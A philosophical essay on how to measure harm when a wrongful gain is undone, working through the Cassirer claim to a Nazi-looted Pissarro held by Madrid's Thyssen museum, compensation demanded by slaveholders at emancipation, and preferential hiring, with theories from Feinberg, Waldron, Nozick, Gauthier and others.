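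Rules of this kind let people rely on what they have bought and encourage owners to look for missing property. California also limits how long an owner can wait, but it gives victims of art theft six years from the day they actually discover where the work is. After that they can no longer sue, and the possessor in effect keeps it. The main difference is when the time limit starts to run. Spanish law counts from the start of possession, even if the owner doesn't know where the property is, and the Cassirers had stopped looking because they thought there was nothing to find.

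### The rulings from 2015 to 2026

Everyone agreed that the Nazis had stolen the painting, so the result depended largely on which law applied. In 2015 Judge Walter chose Spanish law and ruled for the museum. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, agreed in 2017 about Spanish law but called for a trial on whether the museum had known of the theft. Walter found in 2019 that it had not, and the appeals court upheld his judgment in 2020.

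In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that the judges should have used California's test, rather than a federal one, to choose between the two laws. Under California's test, courts apply the law of the government whose interests would suffer more if its law gave way. On 9 January 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied California's test and again chose Spanish law. The museum had bought and displayed the painting in Spain, while California's connection to the dispute was that Claude happened to move there. Judge Consuelo Callahan agreed with the ruling but wrote that it was "at odds with our moral compass" and that Spain should have given up the painting voluntarily.

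In September 2024, California then enacted a statute that applies California law to its residents' claims to stolen art in museums, "[n]otwithstanding any other law or prior judicial decision" (quoted in Boies, Barrett and colleagues, 2024, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The statute covers cases that were still pending. On 10 March 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 decision so that the lower courts could reconsider it under the new statute. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Walter the next month.

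Congress also amended the Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery Act. The amendment took effect in April 2026 and applies to pending lawsuits, according to Lufkin's *Challenges mounting to US laws enacted to aid recovery of Nazi-looted art* (2026). In the cases it covers, it bars defences based on the passage of time, including acquisitive prescription, which it names. The foundation is challenging both laws, and in July Spain's government filed reports supporting the foundation's title, according to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno defiende al Thyssen* (2026).

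Each side has asked Walter to rule in its favour without another trial. On 19 October he said he would decide from the written arguments and cancelled a hearing set for 26 October, according to Libertad Digital's *El Thyssen, a punto de perder una de sus joyas* (2026). In early December 2026 the parties were still waiting for his decision.

### Restitution or a taking of property

If California law applies, an order to hand over the painting is restitution, because the Cassirers have owned it all along. If Spanish law applies, the museum has owned the painting since 1996, and the same order takes its property and gives it to people who no longer have title. In both cases the painting goes from Madrid to California, and the museum's physical loss is the same.

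On Feinberg's account, this loss could be a harm under one law and not the other. Losing the painting sets back the museum's interests either way, but the order violates the museum's rights only if it has a right to the painting. Perry would find this strange, since the same thing happens to the museum under both laws. A defender of Feinberg could reply that the rights are moral and do not change with the choice of law. But then we must know whether the museum has a moral right to the painting, and the two laws differ on whether a holder like the museum is entitled to keep it.

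The entitlement baseline has the same problem. If everyone had respected everyone's rights since 1939, Lilly would have kept her painting, and the museum would not have it even under Spanish law. If we ask only that people respect the rights that existed in 2000, the museum keeps it under Spanish law and loses it under California law. Tom's case didn't have this problem because he had the bicycle for only a month, and nobody thought it had become his.

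A defender of the museum could argue that the later date is more reasonable, because almost all land has changed hands unjustly at some time, and few people would measure a homeowner's losses against a world without those injustices. But measuring from 2000 assumes that time can turn a wrongful gain into a rightful holding, which the Cassirers deny, so the choice of baseline can't settle that dispute.

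French law can go further than either rule. On 5 November 2026 a Paris court ordered the return of another Pissarro, a view of the port of Dieppe, to the heirs of the Jewish banker Salomon Flavian. The court reasoned that annulling the 1941 seizure voids every later sale, including one in London in 2024 (Noce, 2026, *French court orders restitution of Pissarro painting sold at Sotheby's for £1.2m*). A company involved in that sale plans to appeal.

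### What the museum knew

Walter found that the Baron should have been suspicious. A torn label on the back of the painting showed that it had been in Berlin, and someone seemed to have removed other labels on purpose. The gallery's history of the painting mentioned only Paris and gave nothing for the war years. The Baron was an experienced collector, and it was well known that the Nazis had looted art, including many works by Pissarro. There is no evidence that he asked any questions. Walter concluded that the Baron had not possessed the painting in good faith under Swiss law and so never owned it. The museum therefore had to rely on its own years of possession.

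Its lawyers had not checked this painting either. They assumed the Baron had good title to works he acquired before 1980, except for some groups they examined more closely, such as the thirty most famous. They also obtained a pledge of $10 million in other paintings, partly in case some of the collection turned out to belong to someone else. The pledge lasted three years, to match the period in Article 1955. The buyers therefore took the general risk of a bad title seriously and arranged for protection until Spanish law would remove it, though this doesn't show that anybody knew about Lilly.

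The museum was careless, but a search might have found nothing. The painting was not on the lists of looted art, and the published 1954 decision was indexed under "Neubauer". But John Rewald, an expert on Pissarro, had inherited a card recording that the painting "was stolen from Madame Lilly Neubauer", and he might have looked it up if the museum's lawyers had written to him.

What the museum knew in 1993 affects whether it deserves blame for buying the painting, and perhaps who should bear the loss if it gives the painting up. It matters less to whether the museum may keep the painting now, because the museum has known of the family's claim since 2001, and buying something innocently does not by itself justify keeping it after learning whose it was.

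The *30 April 2019 Ruling of Judge John Walter* says that the refusal to return the painting is "inconsistent with" the Washington Principles and the Terezin Declaration, international statements on Nazi-looted art that Spain supports but courts cannot enforce. The museum disagrees, arguing in *The Los Angeles District Court confirms that the Fundación Thyssen is the legitimate owner* (Museo Thyssen, 2019) that the principles also protect people who bought in good faith.

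### The painting, the price and the expectation

The museum could lose the painting, the money it paid, and its expectation of keeping the painting permanently. The foundation bought the collection as a whole, so suppose that $5 million of the price was for the Pissarro, and that the museum would still have that money in cash if it hadn't bought the painting. The painting is now worth $30 million.

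| What happens | The museum has | Compared with just before the return | Compared with no theft in 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the painting | $30m | No change | $25m more |
| It returns the painting and nobody pays | Nothing | $30m less | $5m less |
| It returns the painting and the seller refunds the price | $5m | $25m less | No change |
| It returns the painting and the seller pays its current value | $30m | No change | $25m more |

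On the status quo baseline, the museum loses the painting but not the price as well, because it spent that money in 1993. Counting both would count the same loss twice. On the entitlement baseline measured from 1939, the museum loses the price instead of the painting. If everyone had respected Lilly's rights, the museum would not have had her Pissarro, but it would have kept its $5 million.

Unlike Tom, who paid nothing for the bicycle, the museum paid for the painting. Returning a wrongful gain can therefore leave even a careful buyer below the entitlement baseline, by the amount the buyer paid. The $5 million may overstate the museum's loss, because the museum has shown the painting since 1992 and has already had some of the benefit it paid for. It may also understate the loss. If the museum had spent the money on another painting that rose just as much in value, it would now own a $30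 million painting that was never stolen. Compared with that, the return would leave it $30 million worse off.

The museum's expectation is harder to value. The purchase agreement forbids it to sell any of the collection, so it could never have spent the $25 million rise in value. It did expect to keep exhibiting the painting, and losing that prospect leaves it worse off than it was the day before the return. On the entitlement baseline, though, the museum cannot hold that expectation against the Cassirers, who promised it nothing. The Baron's company, Favorita, promised that it owned the paintings, so the museum may have a claim against Favorita for the full $30 million. Similarly, A had a claim against Madoff for the growth he had promised her, but that claim did not entitle her to B's deposit.

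If Favorita and every earlier seller could still pay, each buyer could recover the price from the seller. The museum would get its $5 million back. Favorita would get back the $300,000 the Baron paid and lose only the $4.7 million profit. The Schoenberg side, which received $275,000 in 1976 for a painting that had cost $16,500, would give up $258,500. These sellers were probably as innocent as the museum, and they made money from the theft. Once they have died or the time for suing them has passed, the last buyer bears the whole loss.

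If the Cassirers had to repay the $5 million to get the painting back, the loss would fall on them instead, and they would be that far below their entitlement baseline because of a sale they knew nothing about. The museum seems the better party to bear the loss, because in 1993 it could examine the painting, question the seller and demand security, whereas the Cassirers could do nothing to prevent the sale. This reason does not depend on punishing the museum and would apply even if its lawyers had been more careful. It is also easier to accept when the buyer is a state museum, which can spread the cost among taxpayers, than when the buyer is a person who has spent her savings.

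The Paris case is harder on the buyer. Sotheby's catalogue disclosed that Flavian had owned the painting and that it was listed as looted, but also said that the owner at the time had settled with Flavian's heirs. According to the heirs' lawyer, only two relatives had signed the settlement. Because the buyer was assured that the problem was solved, the buyer has a strong moral claim to a refund from anyone who gave that assurance or relied on it to sell. Sotheby's says that the court dismissed all claims against it.

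Germany is another candidate to bear the cost, since its government committed the theft, but it already paid Lilly the painting's market value in 1958. The museum's main moral argument is that this payment settled the matter and left the museum with no moral obligation. Barry and Wiens's criterion gives the argument some support, because on their view an innocent beneficiary may owe a victim nothing once someone else has fully compensated her.

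But Lilly accepted money because she thought nobody could return the painting, and the American courts held that she had not given up her right to it. If her heirs recover it, they will have both the painting and the compensation, which is more than they would have had without the theft. That is a good reason for them to repay Germany, but not for the museum to keep the painting, since the museum did not pay the compensation.

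### Waldron on changed circumstances

The case for return assumes that a right violated in 1939 is just as strong today. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questions that assumption in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which is mainly about land taken from indigenous peoples. He argues that what people are entitled to depends on their circumstances, so a holding that began unjustly can become just when circumstances change.

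In Waldron's best-known example, several groups of people live in a dry region, each with its own waterhole. One group starts using another's waterhole without permission, although it has plenty of water at home. This is unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the one it has been intruding on. The intruders would now have a right to share that water even if they had never used it, so it would be unjust to drive them away. Waldron says circumstances have superseded the original injustice.

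He also argues that some claims fade over time. If property rights matter because people build their lives around what they own, someone who has lived without a thing for decades has a weaker claim to it on that ground, while its current holders may have built their lives around it. He allows that some things, such as burial grounds, can stay important to a community that has lost them. He also recognizes the danger that wrongdoers will keep what they took and wait for the victim's claim to fade.

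If an injustice has been superseded, the entitlements that held at the time of the original wrong are no longer the right baseline for judging harm. The holder is now entitled to what it has, so undoing the gain would set back its interests and wrong it, which is a harm even in Feinberg's sense.

The waterhole argument gives the museum little support. The drought gave the intruders a need they did not have before, and nothing similar has happened in Madrid. The museum has hundreds of other paintings. Visitors benefit from seeing this one, but people would also have benefited in 1939, and that would not have justified taking it from Lilly's home.

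The argument about fading claims is more promising, since the family has been without the painting for 87 years and the museum has displayed it for 34. But the museum has known of the claim for most of that time, so it can hardly rely on plans made since 2001. The painting may also be more like a burial ground than a field, because its importance to the Cassirers comes partly from how they lost it, and that has not faded. Article 1955 resembles this part of Waldron's argument, but its three-year period is far too short for a family's attachment to disappear, especially when they do not know where the painting is.

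Lambrecht replied to Waldron in 2025 that some reparative claims survive a change in circumstances. In the waterhole example, the drought gives the intruders a right to drink from now on, but it does not make their earlier intrusion any less wrong. They may still owe the other group an apology, or compensation for the water they took when they had plenty of their own. A victim can therefore lose the right to get a thing back but keep other claims that arose from the theft.

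On this view, even if Waldron's argument entitled the museum to keep the painting, the Cassirers might still be owed a public acknowledgement or some money. It is less clear that the museum would owe it, because the museum did not steal anything. The wrongdoer normally owes repair, and here the wrongdoer is Germany. If the museum owes something too, it would have to be because of something it did itself, such as refusing the family since 2001, or because it still has what the Nazis took.

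Suppose this share came to $3 million. The museum would pay it out of money that was never Lilly's, and would be $3 million worse off than before. The payment would not be the return of stolen property, since by then the painting would rightly belong to the museum. If the payment wronged nobody, it would be because the museum owed the money, just as a careless driver owes damages even if he has to pay them from savings he earned honestly.

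## Slaveholders and the demand for compensation at emancipation

Slaveholders in the British Caribbean and the American South plainly owned other people under the laws of the time, whereas the Madrid museum's ownership of its painting may depend on whether Spanish or California law applies. The labour slaveholders took was still a wrongful gain, because slavery violates rights whether or not the law permits it. When governments ended slavery, slaveholders asked for compensation, and governments responded very differently.

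In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of its empire and set aside £20 million for the owners of about 800,000 people. This was about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, but less than half of what those people would have sold for. In the preamble to the Act, Parliament described the money as compensation to owners for "being deprived of their Right to such Services". The people it freed received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", for up to 45 hours a week without wages, until the colonies ended the scheme in 1838.

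In April 1862, a year into the American Civil War, Congress freed about 3,100 enslaved people in Washington, D.C. It paid owners who swore loyalty to the Union an average of up to $300 per person, and offered the freed people up to $100 each if they emigrated. In 1868, the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred the federal government and the states from paying anyone, including loyal owners, "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave", and made all such claims "illegal and void".

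In Haiti the freed people themselves had to pay. They had won their freedom by revolt, and France had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 without compensating anyone. Haiti declared independence in 1804. In 1825 Charles X of France sent warships with an offer to recognize that independence for 150 million francs, to compensate the former colonists for their lost plantations. Haiti had to borrow from French banks to make the first payment, and in 1838 France cut the total to 90 million. In April 2025 President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that France had put a price on a young nation's freedom, and announced a commission of French and Haitian historians to study the indemnity and make recommendations.

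### What the owners said they had lost

A government may pay slaveholders because it thinks emancipation harms them, or because it can't get the law passed otherwise. British ministers first proposed to lend the planters £15 million, then turned the loan into a larger gift when the planters and their allies objected, which looks much like buying their consent. Paying for consent doesn't imply that emancipation harmed the planters, just as a family that pays a ransom doesn't concede that the kidnapper had any claim to the child. But many people also thought that emancipation took something that belonged to the owners, and this section examines that claim.

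Henry Clay, a senator from Kentucky who owned slaves, said in 1839, "That is property which the law declares to be property." Abraham Lincoln, who hated slavery, told Congress in December 1862 that "in a certain sense the liberation of slaves is the destruction of property". He added that northerners had bought the cotton and sugar and shared in the profits, so southern owners should not bear the whole cost. His argument concerned a benefit shared by a whole population, whereas the owners were claiming for their own losses. British planters similarly argued that Parliament had encouraged slavery for generations and that they had relied on its laws when they bought people.

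The American Anti-Slavery Society rejected slaveholders' claim to compensation in its 1833 *Declaration of Sentiments*. It held that nobody can own a person, so emancipation was "not wronging the master, but righting the slave", and any compensation should go to the slaves. Ralph Waldo Emerson took the same position in an 1863 poem: "The slave is owner, / And ever was. Pay him."

The society also argued that free people would work better than slaves, so planters would end up no poorer. This prediction is about money, not about whether planters had a right to own people. If it had come true everywhere, there would have been no loss to argue about. But many freed people left the plantations when they could, and many planters lost money, so the claim that emancipation did not wrong the planters cannot depend on the prediction.

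The planters' best argument is probably that they relied on the law. Suppose a planter paid £50 for a man in 1825. If slavery had never existed, the planter would still have his £50, so emancipation seems to leave him below his entitlement baseline by that amount, like the museum that bought the Pissarro. But the planter knew he was holding a person, while the museum did not know its painting was stolen. The planter also had years of unpaid labour, and if the man's work was worth £8 a year more than his keep, he had recovered the £50 before 1833. If anyone owes the planter a refund, it is the person who sold him the man, or perhaps the government that assured him the sale was good. The argument might therefore support a modest payment from the British Treasury, but it does not support collecting from Haitians, who had given the colonists no such assurance.

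### Nozick's slave

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every morning, whatever he does. One day the owner tells him that he will escape the next day's beating if and only if he performs some task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, uses the case to show how a threat differs from an offer. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he does not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he does, so telling them apart requires a baseline for comparison.

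Suppose a beating would make the slave worse off by 10 and the task would make him worse off by 4. Compared with the usual course of events, in which he is beaten, doing the task leaves him 6 better off, so the owner has made him an offer. Compared with the morally required course of events, in which nobody beats or owns him, doing the task leaves him at least 4 worse off, so the owner has threatened him. Nozick's two baselines closely resemble the status quo baseline and the entitlement baseline, though he used them to classify proposals, not to measure harm.

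To choose between them, Nozick asks which course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather have no beating and no task, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick's rule does not always favor the morally required course of events. In another of his examples, described in *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981), a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Let us assume that morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs. The addict prefers the usual course of events, so by Nozick's rule the dealer is threatening him with the loss of something he had no right to get.

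Under Nozick's rule, the slaveholder at emancipation is in much the same position as the addict. He prefers the usual course of events, in which he keeps the labour, so a government that orders him to free his slaves or pay a fine is threatening him. The order can still be just. The rule can't settle the question of compensation, because it gives each party the baseline he likes best.

Haiti's position in 1825 was closer to the slave's. The French terms were better than a blockade or an invasion, but they cost Haiti 150 million francs more than recognition without payment would have. A French minister could truthfully have told the Haitians that they would be better off accepting, just as the owner could truthfully tell the slave that the task was better than a beating.

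### Gauthier's masters and slaves

In *Morals by agreement*, the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1986) imagines masters who notice how much they spend on keeping their slaves in order and propose a deal. They will give up coercion if the slaves go on serving them willingly. Both sides would do better than under slavery. But once the coercion has stopped, the former slaves have no reason to keep a bargain that only the coercion made attractive.

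Gauthier wants to show that morality consists of constraints that rational, self-interested people would agree to, so he can't simply assert that slavery is unjust. He concludes that the parties must remove the effects of coercion before they start to bargain. He rejects James Buchanan's proposal to start from whatever people end up with when they don't cooperate, and John Harsanyi's proposal to start from what they could threaten each other with. Nobody may bring into the bargain gains made by worsening someone else's situation. Gauthier calls this condition the "proviso", after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others.

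The argument then depends on what counts as worsening someone's situation. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes Gauthier's answer that I worsen your situation if you do less well than you could expect to do in my absence. To take advantage of you, I must also gain by making you worse off. If I live upstream from you and my waste kills your fish, I have made you worse off, but I would have dumped the waste whether or not you were there, so on Gauthier's view I have not taken advantage of you. A master does take advantage of his slaves, because he would have only his own labour to live on without them, and they could live on their own labour if he were absent.

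Suppose that slavery gives a master 6 a year and a slave 1, that each would have 2 if they had nothing to do with each other, and that free cooperation between them would produce 10. They agree to cooperate, and each takes his starting figure plus half of whatever is left. (In a case this simple, Gauthier's own rule for sharing the benefits also comes to an equal split.)

| Bargaining starts from | Master starts with | Slave starts with | Left to share | Master ends with | Former slave ends with |
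|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| No dealings | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

If the bargain starts from slavery, emancipation leaves the master richer than before, because he has sold his power to coerce. If it starts from no dealings, he falls from 6 to 5. The 1 he loses relative to the status quo was an exploitative advantage, but he keeps an ordinary advantage of 3 over what he would have without the other person's cooperation.

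The master has no right to the 5 either. The former slave may prefer to farm on his own, and the master would then drop to 2 without anyone violating his rights. The master's entitlement baseline therefore depends on what other people would freely have agreed to, and all we can say without guessing is that it excludes anything he could get only by force.

Now suppose that the master demands compensation for the difference between 6 and 5.

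| Who compensates the master | Master | Former slave | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| The former slave | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The top row roughly describes what the Fourteenth Amendment did, the middle row what Congress did in 1862, and the bottom row what Charles X did. Britain fell between the middle and bottom rows, since taxpayers provided the money and the apprentices provided unpaid work. Even in the bottom row, the former slave has 4 instead of 1. Because he gains by emancipation even though he pays for it, such terms were easy to defend as generous.

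The master's demand also ignores the years before emancipation. According to Lehning, Gauthier's proviso requires full compensation, which leaves the victim with no net loss, but not payment at the market rate. The slave had 1 a year and would have had 2 on his own, so the master owes him 10 for ten years of slavery. Over the same years, the master gained 40 compared with having no dealings with the slave. Compensation of 10 seems very little when the slave's own work produced that gain, and disgorgement would require the master to give up all 40. Either debt is a good reason to doubt that, on balance, anyone owed the master money in the year of emancipation.

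An employer can have an exploitative advantage without owning anyone. In 1865 and 1866 several southern states passed "Black Codes" that allowed the arrest of freed people who left an employer before their contracts ended. Kiener reports Zimmerman's view that an offer of badly paid work is coercive if the person making it also prevents the worker from getting something better. If a planter pays wages of 3 because the law keeps his workers from going elsewhere, and has to pay 5 when the law is repealed, he loses 2, but he could not have had that 2 if his workers had been free to leave.

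### Is the fair starting point a rational one?

The master could reply that a hungry man with nothing will accept 2.5, and that it is rational for him to do so. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) sets out Gauthier's answer. People who will accept any deal that beats no deal invite others to demand most of the gains, so it is better to be known as someone who cooperates only on fair terms.

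The legal theorists Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that one person's refusal barely discourages unfair demands, while that person loses every unfair but profitable deal. Each labourer would do better to take the 2.5 and let others hold out, although all of them would do better if everyone held out. Koons repairs the argument by having people refuse to deal with those who accept unfair terms as well as those who propose them. A labourer who takes the 2.5 then loses the cooperation of the other labourers, much as a strikebreaker might.

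However, the repair works for any idea of fairness that enough people share. Each conception of a fair share has its own disposition to hold out for that share, and Koons criticizes Gauthier's choice of baseline by treating the choice among these dispositions as a coordination problem. If Koons is right, people in a former slave society might settle just as firmly on terms that take slavery as the starting point. They could not infer which share is fair from the fact that it is rational to hold out for a fair share.

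Gauthier's test for worsening has a flaw that matters even more here. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, describe a cruel slave owner whose only neighbour is crueller still and would own all his slaves if he were not there. The slaves are therefore better off than they would be without him, so by Gauthier's test he has not worsened their situation. In the worked example, suppose a slave would have 0 under the neighbour. The starting figures are now 2 for the master and 0 for the slave, which leaves 8 to share, and the bargain gives the master 6 and the former slave 4. The master ends up with exactly what slavery gave him.

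One could leave the neighbour's slaveholding out of the comparison, as the English judges left out the robber's shooting of the injured man's leg. That gives the right answer, but only if we already know that the neighbour would be doing wrong. Gauthier's baseline was attractive because it seemed to require only facts about how people would fare without each other. Hubin and Lambeth also observe that the proviso, if applied to all conduct, would forbid some justified punishment. They suggest reading it as part of an account of what justice requires when everybody complies. On that reading it can still describe a fair starting point for bargaining, but it does not settle what to do about people who have been breaking the rule for years.

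### The charge of circularity

On Feinberg's wrongful-setback account, emancipation harmed the slaveholders only if it violated their rights. Someone who says on this account that they were not harmed has therefore already decided that they had no right to their slaves. Clay thought the law had given them that right, so he could use the same account to conclude that they were harmed. Neither could persuade the other by appealing to harm. This problem did not arise with Tom's bicycle, because all three verdicts on his loss rested on the assumption that the bicycle was Vera's.

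Joseph Raz accepted this consequence. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, he says that harm acquires "its specific meaning from the moral theory within which it is embedded". He used this point to argue that the harm principle allows a government to promote good ways of living, which most of the principle's defenders had assumed it forbids. He thought that governments have a duty to provide people with valuable options, and that they harm people by failing in this duty.

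Tahzib shows that others can make the same argument using different duties. A paternalist can say that the government has a duty to protect people from their own weaknesses, so failing to require seatbelts harms them. An inquisitor can say that the government has a duty to save souls. A planter could have said that it has a duty to uphold lawful property, arising from owners' interest in security, and that freeing slaves without compensating their owners therefore harms the owners.

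Tahzib doesn't think just any theory will do. A theory might have to be minimally plausible, or faithful to the concerns that first led people to the harm principle. The planter's theory surely fails both tests, since a principle meant to protect liberty can hardly have been meant to protect owning people. But ruling it out depends on a judgement about slavery, which the planter will reject before anyone gets to the subject of harm.

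Holtug thinks a harm principle that counts every bad effect on a person is no better, because it does too little to protect liberty. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for instance, anyone who helped a slave escape owed $1,000 in damages to the owner, whom Congress called "the party injured". Defining harm in terms of rights excludes the owner's loss, but it also makes the concept of harm nearly redundant, since legislators could just ask whether the owner had a right to the person who escaped.

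Feinberg tried to make the notion of a wrongful setback more specific with fifteen "mediating maxims". One is that setbacks to "patently wicked or morbid interests" are not harms. This might cover an owner who enjoyed dominating people, but it less clearly covers one who wanted to make money from sugar. That is an ordinary interest pursued by wicked means, like Tom's interest in getting to work. Tahzib asks what the fifteen maxims have in common, and why we should accept these and not others. Feinberg deliberately left that open because he thought people could make progress on practical questions without first agreeing on a complete moral theory.

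A defender of the moralized definition can reply that a redundant statement may still be true. If there are good independent reasons why nobody can own a person, then emancipation violated no right of the owners, and it is correct to say that it did not harm them. The reasoning is circular only when someone offers that statement as a reason rather than as a conclusion. This reply seems right, and it means that the abolitionists' slogan about "righting the slave" was sound as long as they argued separately that the slave belonged to himself.

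Tahzib would go further and mostly give up the word "harm", because people who use it in this way hide the theory they are relying on. The word might still be used to mark points on which all serious moral theories agree, such as the right to life and to bodily integrity, as in the claim that slavery harmed the people who endured it. Tahzib doubts that this is enough, because people who call something harmful don't usually mean that moral theories agree about it, and because such agreement is limited. Parliament had no such agreement about property in 1833, when members who owned plantations considered their own view a serious one.

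### Harm without rights

A non-moralized account defines harm without mentioning rights or duties. For example, Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, assumes that whatever diminishes a person's prospects in life harms that person. Deserved punishment is then harmful too, and a life sentence that left the prisoner's prospects no worse would seem to have failed as a punishment. By the same standard, emancipation harmed a planter who had built his prospects on forced labour. On the counterfactual account, emancipation also harmed him, because he has 5 and would otherwise have had 6.

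Clay and the Anti-Slavery Society could both have accepted this without settling who owned whom, but it would have done little to help Clay's case for compensation. Even if emancipation harms the owners, it follows that somebody must pay them only if people who suffer this kind of harm are entitled to compensation. His opponents can deny that premise, since nobody compensates an embezzler for the income he loses when his employer catches him.

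The non-moralized account has a greater advantage in the case of the slaves. Abolitionists described whippings, and children sold away from their mothers, to show that nobody could have a right to do such things. If harm presupposes rights, this argument is backwards, because we would have to know that the slaves had a right not to be whipped before we could say that whipping harmed them. Zimmerman makes the same complaint about definitions of coercion that depend on rights. He says that by the time we can apply them, the only real issue is already settled, and "who would care?" He also mentions John Harris's example of a drunk who falls face down in a puddle while a bystander does nothing. The bystander has a duty to help because the man will die without help, and the duty is not what makes the death a consequence of his inaction.

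Michael Moore, a legal theorist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to reverse this order. He holds that we care about harm to people who have not consented because causing it breaches our moral obligations. But something must explain why we are obliged not to whip people, and the obvious explanation is what whipping does to them.

Not every non-moralized account can use this. Tahzib argues that all the leading ones misclassify cases, and gives two examples against the counterfactual account that have close parallels here. In one, A buys a coffee to give to B and then drinks it himself. B is worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that A has harmed him, though A has only failed to do him a favour. The account likewise implies that a freed man harms his former master by deciding to farm on his own, since the master then has 2 when he could have had 5.

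The other example, like that of the two fires, is about damage that would have happened anyway. Hubin and Lambeth's slave owner could excuse himself on these grounds, since his slaves would have suffered more under his neighbour. An account that exaggerates the owner's complaint may be tolerable, because we can still call his loss a justified harm. An account that implies he did not harm his slaves is much worse.

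Shiffrin's non-comparative account handles the case better. The less cruel owner harms his slaves because they are in pain and captivity, whatever his neighbour would have done. A rich planter who becomes somewhat less rich is like Shiffrin's billionaire, and probably isn't harmed. We can reach these conclusions without first deciding who had a right to what. Shiffrin leaves the list of bad conditions open, but being held in chains clearly belongs on it.

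On the non-comparative account, emancipation could also have harmed some owners. Many of those who claimed compensation under the 1833 Act were women with a few slaves. A widow whose only income came from hiring out two slaves, for example, might have become destitute, which is a bad condition by any standard. She may then have had a claim to help because of her poverty, rather than her property, but the two people she had hired out were at least as poor and would have had one too. Parliament instead paid owners according to the number and assessed value of their slaves, so John Gladstone, a wealthy Liverpool merchant and the father of a future prime minister, received more than £100,000 for about 2,500 people.

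## Groups that lose an unfair advantage in hiring

Unlike a slaveholder, who could name the people whose labour he stood to lose, people who benefit from biased hiring often cannot tell whether they have gained anything, because the bias only improves their chances of getting a job.

Suppose an employer has 10 jobs and 100 equally qualified applicants, and favours a group to which 50 of them belong.

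| How the employer hires | Jobs for the favoured 50 | Jobs for the other 50 | Favoured applicant's chance | Other applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bias | 8 | 2 | 16% | 4% |
| Fairly | 5 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| With a preference for the others | 3 | 7 | 6% | 14% |

When the bias ends, a favoured applicant's chance falls from 16% to 10%. He loses 6 percentage points on the status quo baseline and nothing on the entitlement baseline, because 10% is the chance he would have had under fair treatment. If the employer then prefers the other applicants, his chance falls to 6%. That is 4 points below his entitlement baseline, so the preference needs a justification other than that he is losing an unfair advantage.

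### Three jobs that nobody can identify

The bias gives favoured applicants three more jobs than fair hiring would, but it is hard to say which three. Suppose the employer drew up a fair list of five favoured applicants and five others, then replaced three of the others with favoured applicants. Without seeing the list, we could say only that each of the eight favoured applicants hired has a 3 in 8 chance of owing the job to the bias. Employers rarely keep such a list. If fair hiring would have meant starting again with a different manager and different interviews, each of the eight would have had the same 10% chance of a job as everyone else, and on average fewer than one of them would have been hired. Wingårdh's doubt about whether any fact settles what would otherwise have happened is more serious here than it was for the museum's painting.

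The victims have the same difficulty. The employer rejects 48 of the others, three of whom would have had jobs under fair hiring. If a job is worth $16,000 to the person who gets it, a court could pay each of the 48 $1,000. The total would equal the victims' loss, but 45 people would get money for jobs they would never have had, and the other three would get $1,000 each instead of $16,000.

Innocent beneficiaries may still owe something when nobody can assess what each victim lost, because the victims as a group clearly lost three jobs. Only how to divide those jobs among them is in doubt. Remedies for biased hiring therefore tend to concern the next 10 jobs, for which different people will apply.

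Suppose the employer now hires fairly and turns down a favoured applicant who would have got a job under the old system. He had no job before he applied and has none afterwards, so on the historical account he is not harmed. By the same reasoning, the bias did not harm the three people it excluded, which is much harder to accept. The counterfactual account counts both him and those three as harmed, while Feinberg's account counts only the three, because the employer wronged them. Most favoured applicants lose only a chance. If fair hiring changes just three results, five of the 50 still get jobs and 42 still do not.

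### Who pays for a preference

In *Preferential Hiring* (1973), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended universities that chose women and black candidates over equally qualified white men. She saw this preference as redress for past exclusion, and thought the duty to provide it could outweigh an applicant's right to equal consideration. Young white men had seldom done the excluding, but she thought they had gained from it, if only by growing up confident of their place in the community, and that it was therefore not inappropriate for them to bear the burden.

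Robert Fullinwider replied in *Preferential Hiring and Compensation* (1975) that Thomson had confused two principles. People who willingly benefit from a wrong should perhaps help to pay for it, but it doesn't follow that everyone who benefits should. He used an early version of the driveway story, in which a contractor paves the wrong drive, and he could not see why the owner should pay. Barry and Wiens would disagree about the driveway, but that case differs from hiring because the owner still has the new driveway, while an unemployed 28-year-old has none of the three jobs.

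According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, other critics argued that preferential hiring helps the members of excluded groups whom past wrongs have probably harmed least, since they are well qualified, and burdens the white men least likely to be responsible for those wrongs, since they are young.

Mary Anne Warren answered in 1977 that the losses and gains probably even out over a lifetime, because men whose careers suffer under a preference have usually benefited from discrimination against women at some other time, or will later. In the example, a man who applies once under the bias and once under the preference can expect 0.22 job offers (0.16 plus 0.06), compared with 0.20 from two fair rounds. But a younger man who applies only under the preference can expect 0.06 offers instead of 0.10, and Warren's argument works for him only if he has gained in some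 other way.

James Rachels argued that white applicants often have better credentials only because they faced fewer obstacles. If so, the entitlement baseline changes. Suppose that fair schooling would have produced 75 qualified applicants from the other group instead of 50. With 125 people competing for 10 jobs, each would have had an 8% chance, so the preference leaves a favoured applicant 2 points below his baseline, not 4. However, the 25 people who never qualified get nothing from the preference, because the extra jobs go to the 50 who qualified anyway, as the critics complained.

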